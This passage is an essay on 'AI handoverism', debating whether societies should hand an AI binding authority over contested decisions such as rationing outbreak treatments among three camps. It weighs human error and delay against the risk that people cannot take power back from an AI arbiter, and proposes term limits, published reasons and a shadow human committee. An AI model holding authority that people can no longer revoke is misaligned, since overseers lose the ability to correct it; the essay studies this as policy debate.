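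Outside commentators disagree about whether Amodei's denial resolves anything. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and sees no stable alternative except not building superintelligence. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even the hopeful versions of a handover leave people little self-determination. One AI developer told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but much better than everyone dying.

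Classing a decision as a task or as governance does not show whether it involves uncertainty or equivocality. Dividing medicine among three camps looks like a task because it has a clear start and finish, but it includes deciding whose claim comes first. The label "life-critical" does not separate the two either, since it covers both emergency braking and the rationing of treatments. Nearly everyone agrees on what a car should do when a child runs into the road. But to say that an AI rations treatments "better" than a committee, someone has to choose a measure, and the measure depends on how they interpret need.

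### Bad decisions, delay and delegated authority

People often decide badly, so it is fair to ask why they should lead. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that the Los Angeles court had decided in the companies' favour. The court should have refused 4% of them, and inconsistencies in the paperwork should have reduced the award in another 10%. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. Asylum decisions also vary widely between officials.

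Such errors are a good reason to give AI more of the checking, but they are not evidence that it would choose a better reading. A committee could still choose a cruel one. The procedure offers some protection, because the committee has to publish what each camp loses by its choice. An AI could also apply the committee's stated rule to its past decisions and list the ones that do not fit. Neither safeguard does much good unless someone has the power to replace the committee.

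Delay is a more serious problem during an outbreak, but the agency does not have to settle everything before it acts. All the plans under discussion send at least 300 treatments to Camp A, so those trucks can leave immediately. The other 300 would avert between 15 deaths (if they all went to Camp C) and 30 (if they all went to Camp A). If each day of waiting reduced that benefit by 5%, a day's discussion would lead to between 0.75 and 1.5 more deaths. The committee could set a deadline and a fallback plan. Any fallback gives an advantage to the people who prefer it, so the parties should agree on one before they know which camp will fall ill.

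A society could also give an AI the authority to interpret. The UK Supreme Court could set the test for gay asylum applicants because the law gave it that power, and more data would not have given anyone else that power. A parliament could make an AI's reading of "need" binding by law. People already accept binding decisions from arbitrators they have never met. If all three camps agreed in advance to accept the AI's reading, its answer would settle their dispute in practice, even if some of them still thought it wrong.

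This is a good objection to Li's claim that AI "cannot" settle conflicting interpretations. Li would reply that a person must be responsible for a judgement. But legislators could take responsibility for the AI they appointed, much as ministers do for their officials.

Whether the camps should agree to an AI arbiter is a harder question. Camps A and B might vote for one that Camp C had good reason to fear. Each camp might expect the AI to share its own idea of need, as participants did in the experiment with GPT-4o. The camps would also need a way to take the power back, which would be harder if nobody had made these decisions for ten years. They could start with a one-year term, require the AI to publish its reasons, and keep a human committee that decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's answers.
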